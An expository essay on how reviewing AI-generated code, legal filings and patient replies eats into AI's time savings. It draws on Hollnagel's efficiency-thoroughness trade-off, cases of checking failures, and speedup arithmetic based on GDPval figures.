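# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in reviewing AI-generated work

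## What reviewing AI-generated work involves, and the claim about its cost

AI systems now draft computer code, legal arguments and letters that people used to write. These drafts usually need *review*, which means that a person or another AI system checks them, and corrects them if necessary, before anyone uses them. Review takes up time, which most organizations adopt AI to save. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle holds that people and organizations constantly trade thoroughness against efficiency and cannot maximize both at once. Applied to AI-generated work, the principle leads to the claim that when careful checking would use up most of the time AI saves, the business case for AI itself pushes organizations to check less.

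*Thoroughness* here means the share of possible errors that a review checks for. Time is only a rough measure of it, since running good tests for a minute may check for more errors than rereading for an hour. An *escaped error* is one that passes review and reaches whoever uses the work.

### Three reviews

Programmers on a shared project usually submit each change as a *pull request*, a proposal that a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the shared code. The proposer may now be a *coding agent*, an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps with little human input. Suppose an agent has rewritten how an online shop calculates discounts. The reviewer reads the changed lines, works out what the code will do with an expired voucher or an empty basket, runs the tests, and considers whether the change fits how the rest of the program handles prices. If something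 is wrong, she repairs it or sends the change back. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, groups reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating as the "oversight burden". The arithmetic below treats *checking time* separately, meaning the minutes spent looking for errors but not repairing them.

When an AI system drafts a legal argument, a reviewer can look up each citation, but some errors take more than that to find. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two English cases of actual or suspected AI use by lawyers, describes a housing claim that relied on a nonexistent decision called *El Gendi*. The citation number given for it belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates, so a reviewer who confirmed only that the number existed would have missed the error. The claim also stated that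 the Housing Act requires a council to house someone who is waiting for a review of a homelessness decision, when the Act says that the council "may" do so. A reviewer would have to open the statute to catch that mistake. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds further checks, such as whether a quotation is faithful, whether the argument overstates its authority and whether the analysis is sound. Formal rules tend to cover only the quicker checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, mentions a change to one American state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

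Patients can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system places a draft beside the patient's message and the clinician either edits it or starts from a blank page. Health systems adopted this because clinicians were receiving too many messages and answering them outside working hours. If a patient asks whether to go on taking a tablet that makes her dizzy, a careful clinician compares the draft with her dose, her other medicines and her last blood pressure reading, and then considers whether the reply should have told her to come in. Missing advice is hard to catch because, as *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out, the reader has to notice something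 that is absent. Going by the timings in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a whole reply takes two or three minutes, so one more minute of checking would add a third to a half to that time.

### Why drafts come faster than judgments

Code review used to keep pace with code writing because experienced engineers happened to read code faster than junior colleagues could write it, as the software engineer Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review*. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. People read no faster than before, and code review has become the bottleneck in many firms.

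Reading is often the smaller part of the job. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) write in *Managing Verification Debt* that before relying on an AI-generated claim, a scientist may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result, consult another expert or run an experiment. These steps take just as long when the claim turns out to be right. The length of a draft doesn't predict the work either, since one sentence can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may need very little checking. The work also depends on the reviewer, because a claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe two cost curves. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time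 and experience.

The contrast is less sharp than that, because AI can check work as well as write it. Osmani uses coding agents to sort the pull requests to his own projects and reports that this has changed how he spends his time. AI can review work about as fast as it can produce it. It is less clear whether an AI review can replace a person's, and Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI system checking another may share its blind spots. Celik and Al-Hashimi add that more capable models help with verification but also give researchers more interconnected material and draw them into fields they know less well.

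A fluent draft also removes some of the clues that reviewers used to rely on to find errors. A colleague's hurried report often contains careless sentences, which show a reader where to slow down, but a language model writes an invented citation as smoothly as a real one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) says: "Plausibility is what generation produces; reliability is what verification has to check." *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, argues that if a tool gives no signal of its own confidence, the reviewer has no basis for checking less than everything. The lawyer in *From Process to Evidence* faces this problem. Nobody has measured where her tool tends to fail on her kind of task, so she must either verify all of its output or accept a significant risk. How long a thorough check takes therefore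 depends on how much *could* be wrong, and a flawless draft takes nearly as long to check as a faulty one.

### The claim in five premises

The argument from these facts to less checking has five steps.

1. AI shortens the production of work more than it shortens the checking of it.
2. For some tasks, thorough checking takes back most of the time saved.
3. Organizations adopt AI for the saving, and they measure the time that is easy to see.
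4. The pressure to keep the saving therefore falls on checking.
5. Escaped errors surface later, and somebody else often pays for them.

*Time saved* is the time a task takes without AI minus the time it takes with AI, both measured until the finished work is handed over. For example, a task might take 40 minutes by hand. With AI, writing the prompt and waiting for the draft might take 5 minutes, and checking the draft thoroughly might take 35, assuming for now that it needs no repair.

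| How the worker does the task | Prompting and waiting | Checking | Total | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | – | – | 40 | – |
| With AI, thorough check | 5 | 35 | 40 | 0 |
| With AI, 10-minute skim | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The careful worker saves nothing. The worker who skims appears to save 25 minutes, which is exactly the 25 minutes of checking he left out. Writing *H* for the time by hand, *P* for prompting and waiting, *C* for a thorough check and *V* for the check that actually took place, the time saved splits into two parts:

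*H* − *P* − *V* = (*H* − *P* − *C*) + (*C* − *V*)

The first bracket is the time that would still be saved after a thorough check, and the second is the time saved by checking less. Here they are 0 and 25 minutes. Repairs widen the difference between the two workers. If the thorough check finds an error that takes 5 minutes to fix, the careful worker finishes in 45 minutes, which is 5 minutes longer than doing the task by hand. The worker who missed the error spends no time fixing it.

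If the thorough check took 15 minutes instead of 35, perhaps because the draft linked to the exact passages it relies on, the careful worker would finish in 20 minutes and save 20. A 10-minute skim would save 25 minutes, only 5 more than the thorough check. The firm would then have a good reason to use AI even if everybody reviewed properly.

Most real tasks probably lie between the two. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts preparing a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the AI draft against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6. The second analyst appears to save 84 minutes, but a proper review would have reduced the saving to 56. Lijo calls the other 28 minutes borrowed, because the consequences depend on who finds the wrong figures. Reviewers of such tasks still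 face pressure to skim, but AI would save them time even if they reviewed the draft properly.

### Which tasks the claim covers

The argument depends on the size of *C*, which varies enormously. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how the effort of checking compares with the effort of doing. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) collects everyday cases where checking is easy, such as running a piece of code, redoing a sum on a calculator or clicking a link to see whether it works. The link is a weaker example, because clicking it shows only that a page exists, just as looking up the number beside *El Gendi* shows only that a case with that number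 exists. The reader still has to find out whether the page supports the claim.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei notes that checking is quick with an answer key or a wide set of test cases, though somebody has to produce the key. The size of the request also matters. Gəruslu contrasts a prompt for a single test, which confirms that a payment function rejects an unsupported currency, with a prompt for the complete server side of a shopping-cart system. An engineer gets a few lines with one stated purpose from the first prompt, but many files and many design decisions nobody asked her about from the second. According to Gəruslu, the effort of oversight grows faster than the size of the output.

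Lawyers have argued about premise 2 more openly than most professions. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that any efficiency gain from AI in legal practice brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, so the net value is often negligible. It bases this on lawyers' professional duty to answer for the accuracy of everything they put before a court. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025), written for a general audience, calls the idea a hypothesis. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a rebuttal in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, responds that lawyers have always verified things, including junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from nothing, even with the added checking. It also criticizes Yuvaraj for offering no timings, though it offers few itself.

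Both sides could be right about different work. A lawyer who researches a point in the traditional way has read the cases by the time she cites them, so much of the checking happens within the 40 minutes. When an AI supplies the citations, reading the cases becomes a separate task, and a reader who replied to the Slaw article notes that confirming a case does *not* exist can take quite a while. Routine drafting from familiar material includes no such hidden checking. According to the rebuttal, people also misstate judgments and rely on summaries. A fair value for *C* is the time needed to bring an AI draft up to the standard of work done by hand, and a stricter check would raise the quality above that standard.

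### Why the pressure lands on checking

Premise 3 is about what organizations measure. The time between a request and a finished-looking draft is easy to record. Checking time is harder to record because the checking often happens in another program or at another person's desk. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a headline figure of an 80% reduction in task time, but states that its method cannot account for time people spend validating the output outside the conversation. A manager who plans around such a figure has already assigned the checking time to other work.

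A worker who has to deliver the expected saving then has few ways to do so. In the example, prompting and waiting take only 5 minutes, so shortening them saves almost nothing. Checking takes 35 minutes, and cutting it doesn't visibly change the product, because a draft looks the same after a skim as after a thorough review that found nothing wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the reviewer who skims a code change as making a cost-benefit decision, which seems more accurate than calling the reviewer lazy. Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't solve the problem, since an approval shows that a review took place but not how thorough it was.

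Skimming can be a sound decision. Osmani argues that the review a change needs depends on what happens when it breaks, how long the code will live and how many people have to understand it. Somebody building a tool for a dozen friends may reasonably look at very little. Premise 5 matters because it separates that person, who will meet her own errors, from a worker whose errors affect others. When a false citation reaches a court, the judges weigh the time and expense it has caused the other parties and the court. A wrong figure in a brief affects whoever acts on it. Catalini and colleagues conclude that releasing unverified work can become rational for a firm, because the firm keeps the gain and spreads the risk. The problem grows when people start building on a claim before it has been checked, which Celik and Al-Hashimi call "verification debt", because each later step that depends on the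 claim makes an error in it more damaging. Some of the consequences do fall on the person responsible: English courts can make lawyers pay for the expense they cause and refer them to their regulators. Where such penalties are likely and heavy, premise 5 is weaker and people have less incentive to skim.

### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Whether AI speeds up drafting more than checking, and how much of the time saved a thorough check takes back, have to be measured. Accounts of working time up to handover and experiments that time people with and without AI provide evidence on both questions. Tests of faster checking methods help with the second, since the claim no longer applies to a task if a method cuts *C* from 35 minutes to 15. Surveys and firms' own productivity figures can show what organizations count as a saving. The best sources on the later consequences of missed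 errors are court judgments and incident reports, which trace a particular error to the people it affected. They cannot show how often errors are missed, because they leave out the ones nobody noticed.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it is about causes. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how much checking is worthwhile for someone who bears a given share of the losses from errors, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Code review records can show that pull requests received less scrutiny after a firm adopted coding agents, but that drop could come from pressure to keep the time saving, from *over-trust* (believing that an AI system errs less often than it does), or from drafts that had become good enough to need less checking. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes the time limit, the reviewer's beliefs or the quality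 of the drafts while holding the other two fixed.

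## Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness principle

The fourth premise, that pressure to keep the saving leads people to check less, is based on an idea from the study of industrial accidents. Erik Hollnagel is a psychologist who has worked since 1971 in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, where investigators have usually looked for "human error" when something went wrong. In his 2009 book, *The ETTO Principle*, he rejects the assumption behind that search, that failures and successes have different origins. He argues that people at work constantly adjust to conditions, usually by giving up some thoroughness, and that this habit produces both successes and accidents.

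### Preparing and doing

The book defines the trade-off as one between the time and effort people spend preparing an activity and the time and effort they spend doing it. In his slides on air traffic management, also titled *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) calls the two sides "time to think" and "time to do". Thinking covers recognizing the situation, choosing and planning. In *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, Hounsgaard (2018) gives a stricter definition from her work on patient safety in Denmark. A thorough person goes ahead only when confident that the conditions for success are in place and that the action won't have unwanted results. An efficient person spends just enough for the result to be acceptable.

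An activity needs at least a minimum of both efficiency and thoroughness. Someone who plans for too long has too little time left to act and may miss new events. Someone who plans too little may act on a false assumption or see only what they expected to see. Hollnagel's book also gives a reason to save time even when nobody is pressing for it. People seldom know how long a task will take or when the next interruption will come, so time saved now is a reserve.

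The slides include an example from the approach controllers at Frankfurt airport. A clearance takes about 4.7 seconds to speak in the standard wording and about 3 in the clipped version that controllers use. Each arriving aircraft needs about 14 transmissions, and at peak times more than 50 aircraft arrive in an hour. If all 700 transmissions were as long as the standard clearance, they would fill 55 minutes of the hour, leaving five minutes for the pilots to read the instructions back. The clipped wording brings the total down to 35 minutes, so at peak times the airport depends on its controllers not following the rule to the letter.

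Trade unions have long known that output collapses when employees follow every procedure exactly, and they use this as a form of protest called work-to-rule. In his book, Hollnagel uses the tactic to argue that universal thoroughness would devastate productivity without necessarily making anyone safer. Part of the problem is the number of rules. According to the slides, emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies.

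### The rules people economize by

People make this trade-off using rules of thumb instead of calculating it afresh for each task, and Hollnagel has collected phrases that reveal these rules. Most of the wording below is from his slides, and the last phrase is from Hounsgaard's list of 17. The examples from AI review are invented.

| The rule | How it might sound in the review of an AI draft |
| --- | --- |
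| "Looks fine" | The brief reads well, so the analyst leaves the company filings closed. |
| "Normally OK, no need to check" | The last thirty drafts were right. |
| "It looks like X (so it probably is X)" | The citation has the right format, so the case must exist. |
| "Must be ready in time" | The court's deadline is five o'clock. |
| "Has been checked by someone else" | The approver knows that a colleague has been through the draft. |
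| "Will be checked by someone else" | The colleague knows that an approver will see it. |
| "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" | The reviewer doesn't know this part of the program and accepts the agent's design. |

These rules work most of the time, which is why people keep them, but they also let people check in name only. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) recalls a joke among hospital nurses about the "goldfish check", in which a nurse holds up a bag of clear fluid and a colleague across the ward confirms that it is saline, though from there she can see only that it has no goldfish in it.

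The two rules about somebody else do the most damage when combined. Hounsgaard traces a Danish case in which a patient with suspected cancer has a CT scan. The family doctor reads only the headings of the scan report, because that has always worked and saves time for other patients. He expects the headings to contain every finding that needs action. The hospital staff put only the finding about the suspected cancer in the heading, as their procedure requires, and leave any incidental findings in the text below. Physicians at the spine centre that next receives the patient are supposed to assess the scan, but normally look only at the family doctor's referral and the patient's age. They explained that they must assess all referrals on the day they arrive, and that the hospital and the family doctor have already checked. An incidental finding can therefore pass three groups of professionals,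 each with a sensible reason for not looking further.

An AI draft can pass through review the same way. An analyst skims the AI-written brief because her manager has to approve it. The manager approves it after a glance because the analyst knows the company and has already worked on the brief. Before AI, the manager had some reason to rely on her, since she couldn't have written the brief without reading the filings. Now she may not have opened them, so "has been checked by someone else" is less true, but the manager sees no change because the same kind of document arrives from the same person.

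Hospitals have tried to ensure a genuine second check by requiring two nurses to verify certain high-risk medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that the second check ranges from independent verification to a "primed" confirmation of what the first nurse has just found, and that a signature doesn't show which took place. In the survey *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28% of the nurses agreed that the double-check is often a superficial routine, and nearly half acknowledged that two colleagues sometimes make the same error. Only 7% thought there were too many checks. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff who had to spot errors while preparing an opioid performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

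Double-checking is popular, but whether two checkers catch more errors than one is not settled. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses where staff had double-checked the prescription. The same paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent. Independence matters because reviewers who rely on each other may each check less carefully. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 errors in 100. Two careful reviewers working independently would miss 4. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 50 in 100, together they would miss 25, more than the 20 that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

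### Shortcuts in hindsight

Hollnagel's book opens with a man who lost his thumb to a circular saw, a case from a 1931 accident-prevention manual. The man had pushed a board past the blade with his fingers, though his employer had provided a push stick. He explained that he had always done it that way, about twenty times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 cuts. The accident turned what had been a quick way of splitting boards into a violation of instructions.

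Hollnagel concludes that an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is "never wrong in itself". People have to make approximate adjustments because time and information are short, and the adjustments sometimes fail for the same reason. He complains that organizations expect people to be efficient and thorough at once, or rather to be thorough "when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". *Failures and ETTO* (Vinson, 2006) quotes an earlier version of this complaint, in which Hollnagel calls the demand unreasonable. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind in which operators can go wrong by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation or by departing from it in a way that doesn't work.

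Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of the book for people who work on patient safety, retells a cancer case from the book that is harder to judge. A farmer had put off seeing a doctor until calving season ended, and then wanted to start chemotherapy before haymaking. His oncologist, who saw 35 other patients on the day of the first visit, was about to leave for a two-week conference. They scheduled the treatment before the final pathology report arrived. The report put the oncologist's diagnosis, stomach cancer, in large type on the front page, and the pathologist's, lymphoma, in small type on the second. Nobody noticed the difference, and the farmer died after five months of the wrong chemotherapy. Each of these choices would have looked like good service if the two diagnoses had agreed.

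Hollnagel is right that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, but a shortcut can still be unreasonable given what the person could have known beforehand: how likely it was to fail, how bad the failure would be, who would suffer from it and how long the careful way would have taken. The saw operator could have picked up a push stick in seconds. His experience was also weaker evidence than it must have felt. If the true risk had been one accident in 500 cuts, he would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of making 1,500 cuts without injury. Someone who skims AI drafts has even weaker evidence, and "normally OK" may mean only that nobody has complained. A saw injures its operator at once, while a missed error may surface months later in somebody else's work, or never.

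The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how such choices add up over time. People look for workable ways to do a job within two limits: if the work costs too much, the organization fails, and if it takes too much effort, the workers can't keep it up. Management pushes away from the first limit and workers move away from the second, and both movements carry the work toward a third limit, beyond which it is no longer safe. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, uses the usual name for this, "Migration to the Boundary". No one has to decide to be unsafe, because each small saving works and becomes the starting point for the next. The third limit is hard to see from inside the system, which is why Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that operators need to know how their actions move the system toward or away from the edge. A team that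 reads every line of AI-written code in January and only samples it by June may have drifted in this way, or it may have learned where the agent is reliable, and it can't tell which without some measure of the errors that get past review.

### Thoroughness before efficiency

Hollnagel also describes the reverse emphasis, thoroughness before efficiency, which he shortens to TETO. He argues in his slides that efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present. For example, a day spent writing good tests for a shop's discount rules makes every later change to those rules quicker to check.

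Hollnagel advises insisting on thoroughness at the transitions between subsystems, where one group hands something to another and both productivity and safety depend on the handover. Insisting on it everywhere would amount to a permanent work-to-rule. Letting everyone choose efficiency would put the system at risk, perhaps quite soon.

An incident from the book, again retold by Patient Safety Solutions, shows what can go wrong at such a point. A sightseeing company flew an old aircraft with unreliable fuel gauges, so the crew measured the fuel by dipping the tanks. Normally the main tanks held the fuel for the flight and the auxiliary tanks held a reserve. One day it was the other way round, which the briefing mentioned but didn't stress. The pilot asked the technician whether the main tanks had been dipped, and the technician truthfully said yes. The engines failed soon after take-off and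 the crew made an emergency landing. The pilot needed to know how much fuel there was and in which tanks, but from the answer the pilot learned only that the technician had done the check.

For AI-generated work, the transitions include merging a pull request, filing a document with a court or sending a reply to a patient. Until then, the person who made the draft can correct an error before other people act on it. A programmer can therefore reasonably skim ten experimental versions of a function and closely read the eleventh, which she will merge. At the handover, "I've checked it" is about as informative as the technician's yes. A note listing which sources the analyst opened and which figures she left unverified would be more useful to the approver.

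To follow this advice, an organization needs more than a policy. It has to protect time for careful handovers, because the spine centre's same-day target applied at exactly the point where a thorough look at the scan was most valuable. It also has to know which handovers are critical. In Hounsgaard's case, each group thought the others were dealing with the matter.

### Does the principle fit review?

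Hollnagel's definition needs some adjustment to apply to reviewing AI-generated work. He contrasts preparing an activity with doing it, but a reviewer starts after the draft exists. Writing the prompt is preparation for drafting, while checking the draft prepares only for the next step, such as merging, filing or sending it. On that reading, Hounsgaard's definition fits well, because a thorough clinician sends the reply only when confident that the conditions for sending it are met.

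In Hollnagel's examples, preparation competes for time with the activity itself, as when a controller who speaks in full sentences runs out of airtime. Merging a change takes one click, so even an hour of review leaves plenty of time to merge. Review competes instead with the next draft in the queue, or with the saving that a manager has promised. A reviewer with no queue and no savings target has much less reason to skimp, although boredom may still cause some skimping.

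According to Hollnagel, no activity can be expected to succeed without at least some thoroughness. Physical work often enforces this minimum, since nobody can split a board without first putting it on the saw table. But a person can send a draft without reading it, and may mistake having sent it for success.

Some of the work is also both checking and producing, as when a clinician rewrites a sentence while comparing the draft with the patient's record. People can also be thorough before the draft is generated, by making smaller requests or writing the tests first, which is preparation in Hollnagel's original sense.

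Hollnagel regards the trade-off as a feature of people and organizations. His book allows that designers could build it into a machine, though the machine would follow an algorithm where people use rules of thumb. Experiments would have to show whether today's AI reviewers skip checks in a similar way. The principle applies more directly to managers. Hollnagel argues that trade-offs play a larger role in their work than on the shop floor, because their information is scattered and they are far from operations. A manager who plans around a headline figure for time saved makes such a trade-off before any reviewer opens a draft.

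### Evidence and objections

Hollnagel's book relies largely on cases in which reasonable people had been taking shortcuts before an accident. They had presumably taken the same shortcuts on uneventful days, so the cases can't show how much a given shortcut raises the risk. Observing ordinary work comes closer to measuring that.

The most useful study of this kind is *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant and Guthrie, 2017). It used 1,787 hours of observation and 62 interviews to examine how eight general practices in Scotland and England handled requests for prescriptions made without seeing a doctor. Some practices let receptionists issue certain medicines that a doctor hadn't already authorized for repeat use, while others sent every such request to a doctor. Most of the practices that favoured speed did so because their workload left them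 little choice. This fits the prediction in Hollnagel's book that when demands for output are high, people reduce thoroughness until they meet those demands.

Workload alone didn't determine how practices balanced efficiency and thoroughness, though. Two of the urban practices each had about 9,000 patients, served deprived areas and received around 2,000 requests a week. In one, an experienced secretary could issue and amend a wider range of medicines than any other receptionist in the study, with little oversight. In the other, receptionists could issue only authorized repeats, and everything else went to a doctor. The difference may have come from the secretary's long knowledge of the patients or the second practice's strict division between clerical and clinical work.

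Grant and Guthrie also disagree with Hollnagel on one point. They read him as tying safety to thoroughness alone, but in these practices speed protected patients too, because late prescriptions delay treatment and a doctor busy with prescriptions isn't seeing anyone else. Similarly, spending an extra minute on one AI-drafted reply to a patient delays the reply to another. The study didn't measure errors, so it doesn't show which practices balanced speed and thoroughness better.

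Published criticism has focused on Safety-II, an approach Hollnagel later built on the same idea, in which organizations study why work usually goes right. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, calls its main tenets untested and finds no peer-reviewed evidence that they are valid. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) are more sympathetic. In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, they accept that everyday adjustments cause both success and failure, but they find few studies that test whether acting on this insight improves care. In 2009, Patient Safety Solutions called the ETTO principle itself "a great concept looking for a useful application" and expected it to be most useful in designing new processes.

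In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) accuses Hollnagel of asserting without evidence that preventing accidents competes with productivity, and argues that the most effective safety measures increase productivity. Her objection is a good one against anyone who treats the terms of the trade-off as fixed. But it doesn't refute a narrower version of the ETTO principle, that people with given tools and a given amount of time can't maximize both efficiency and thoroughness. Better tools, such as drafts that link each statement to its source, let reviewers be both more efficient and more thorough.

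A more basic worry is that the principle predicts nothing, because it fits every outcome. If a reviewer skims a draft and misses an error, she favoured efficiency. If she reads it closely and misses the deadline, she favoured thoroughness. If all goes well, she struck a good balance. The principle is even harder to refute because Hollnagel insists that a trade-off is never wrong in itself, and case studies won't help much. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that even accidents haven't always been enough to prove safety theories wrong, and they use Hollnagel's own phrase for how assumptions shape an investigation, "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". An investigator who looks for a trade-off will always find one, because everyone could have spent longer on something.

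The objection holds against the bare claim that people trade thoroughness for efficiency. The best reply is that the principle becomes testable once someone specifies what will shift the balance and in which direction. Researchers studying how people review AI drafts could commit in advance to predictions like these.

| Change, with the drafts kept the same | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
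| --- | --- | --- |
| The queue grows longer | Reviewers check each draft for fewer possible errors | They check as much as before and the queue simply waits |
| Reviewers answer personally for escaped errors | They check more and finish fewer drafts | Their checking stays the same |
| The firm adds a second approver | The first reviewer checks less | The first reviewer checks as much as before |

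Some evidence is consistent with these predictions. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists high workloads, frequent interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to proper checks. *Participants' speed-accuracy trade-off behavior in high-stress situations in simulator studies* reports that some people in a driving simulator and a virtual factory gave up accuracy for speed, and failed tasks because they ignored obvious visual cues. Only some participants did this, which suggests that the predictions will hold better for groups than for individuals.

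The nursing review also lists low perceived risk as a barrier. Hollnagel's rules include beliefs of this kind ("normally OK, no need to check") as well as pressure ("must be ready in time"). The ETTO principle covers both, but only pressure supports the claim about AI's business case. If reviewers skim because they trust the system too much, giving them more time won't help much, but telling them the system's true error rate might.

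## Accounting for time saved when review is counted

According to Premise 2, a thorough check uses up most of the time AI saves on some tasks. We can calculate how long a check must take for this to happen.

### A ceiling on speedup

The speedup is the time by hand, *H*, divided by the total time with AI. That total is at least *P* + *V*, the time for prompting, waiting and checking, and more if the draft needs repair, so

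speedup ≤ *H* / (*P* + *V*)

For a thorough review, *C* replaces *V*. In the 40-minute example, a 35-minute check gives a ceiling of 40/40, or no speedup. A 15-minute check raises the ceiling to 40/20, a twofold speedup. A faster model can shorten only the waiting. Even if the draft appeared instantly and without a prompt, the 15-minute check would limit the speedup to 40/15, or about 2.7.

Lijo compares this bound to Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers. If a quarter of a program's running time can't be reduced, no improvement to the rest can make the program more than four times as fast. Lawfare applies similar reasoning to the legal system, where the speed at which judges resolve disputes and lawyers understand contracts limits how much AI can speed up legal work without weakening oversight.

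Even a low ceiling on speedup allows a large time saving. Working 4 times as fast saves 75% of the time, 10 times as fast saves 90%, and 100 times as fast saves 99%, so most of the possible saving comes from the first few multiples.

### OpenAI's figures with review included

The best public numbers for the formula come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected real work, such as slide decks, spreadsheets and customer support conversations, from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared AI and human versions without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks compared, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI draft.

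OpenAI said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the figure and noted that it counts only the model's running time. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than experts, so it took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft.

The paper also works out what happens if an expert reviews the draft and redoes the whole task whenever the draft isn't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the human version 39% of the time. If the other 61% have to be redone, the expected time is

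4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast. The same calculation for OpenAI's earlier models reverses their order.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup, drafting time only | Speedup with review and redoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 |

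GPT-4o wrote drafts fastest but would have slowed the experts down. Under this procedure, a single attempt saves time only if the share of usable drafts is larger than the time spent on waiting and review as a share of *H*, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o's share of usable drafts is well below that, and o4-mini's is barely above it.

Most of the lost time comes from the assumption that every losing draft needs a complete redo. Lijo relaxes this by letting the repair of a losing draft take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo. The speedup for GPT-5 then lies between 1.12 and 404/(4.5 + 109), or 3.56. The upper figure would be the same if every draft were perfect.

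Other GDPval results suggest where in that range the true figure might lie. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the losing GPT-5 drafts. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redoes only the drafts in those two groups, at most 18 in 100, and sends out the rest as they are, the average time falls to about 185 minutes and the speedup is about 2.2. This estimate is rough because the models did worse on longer tasks, so the drafts that need redoing probably take longer than the average 404 minutes.

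These numbers only partly support premise 2. Checking alone uses up 109 of the roughly 400 minutes GPT-5 appears to save, a little over a quarter. Review uses up most of the saving only if it includes redoing failed drafts from scratch.

The 109 minutes is also an imperfect measure of a thorough check. It is how long graders took when they first saw a task, including the time to read the request and its reference files. They were ranking two or more versions, while a reviewer at work would normally have one draft and might already know the files. But a grader can decide that one slide deck is better than another without tracing every figure to its source. The calculation also leaves out the time to write the prompt. GDPval's prompts came with full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average.

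The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because somebody usually reviews a professional's work too and the 404 minutes don't include that time. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes reviewing the human version, the unaided total would be 513 minutes and the ceiling would rise to about 4.5.

### Better models and the same ceiling

GPT-5 is no longer current, and later models produce usable drafts much more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that experts judged the model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for the newer model. The table below uses these figures in the same formula, keeping GPT-5's drafting time and the 109 minutes of review. The table overstates the progress somewhat because the newer figures include ties, unlike GPT-5's 39%.

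| Share of drafts accepted | Minutes spent redoing | Total minutes | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 246 | 360 | 1.12 |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 118 | 231 | 1.75 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 61 | 175 | 2.32 |
| 100% | 0 | 114 | 3.56 |

Better drafts need fewer repairs, which brings the speedup closer to the ceiling. They don't raise the ceiling, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which drafts are good and has to check them all. A better model can even lower the ceiling if it takes longer to produce a draft. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as experts, which on a 404-minute task could mean up to 37 minutes of waiting. The ceiling would then be about 2.8, unless the worker did something else while waiting.

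With perfect drafts, review would take up 109 of the remaining 114 minutes, leaving almost nothing else to cut. The ceiling on time saved rises only if each check becomes quicker or some drafts go out unchecked. Whether it is sensible to leave drafts unchecked depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how much harm an error does, and can be worked out using mathematical models of checking.

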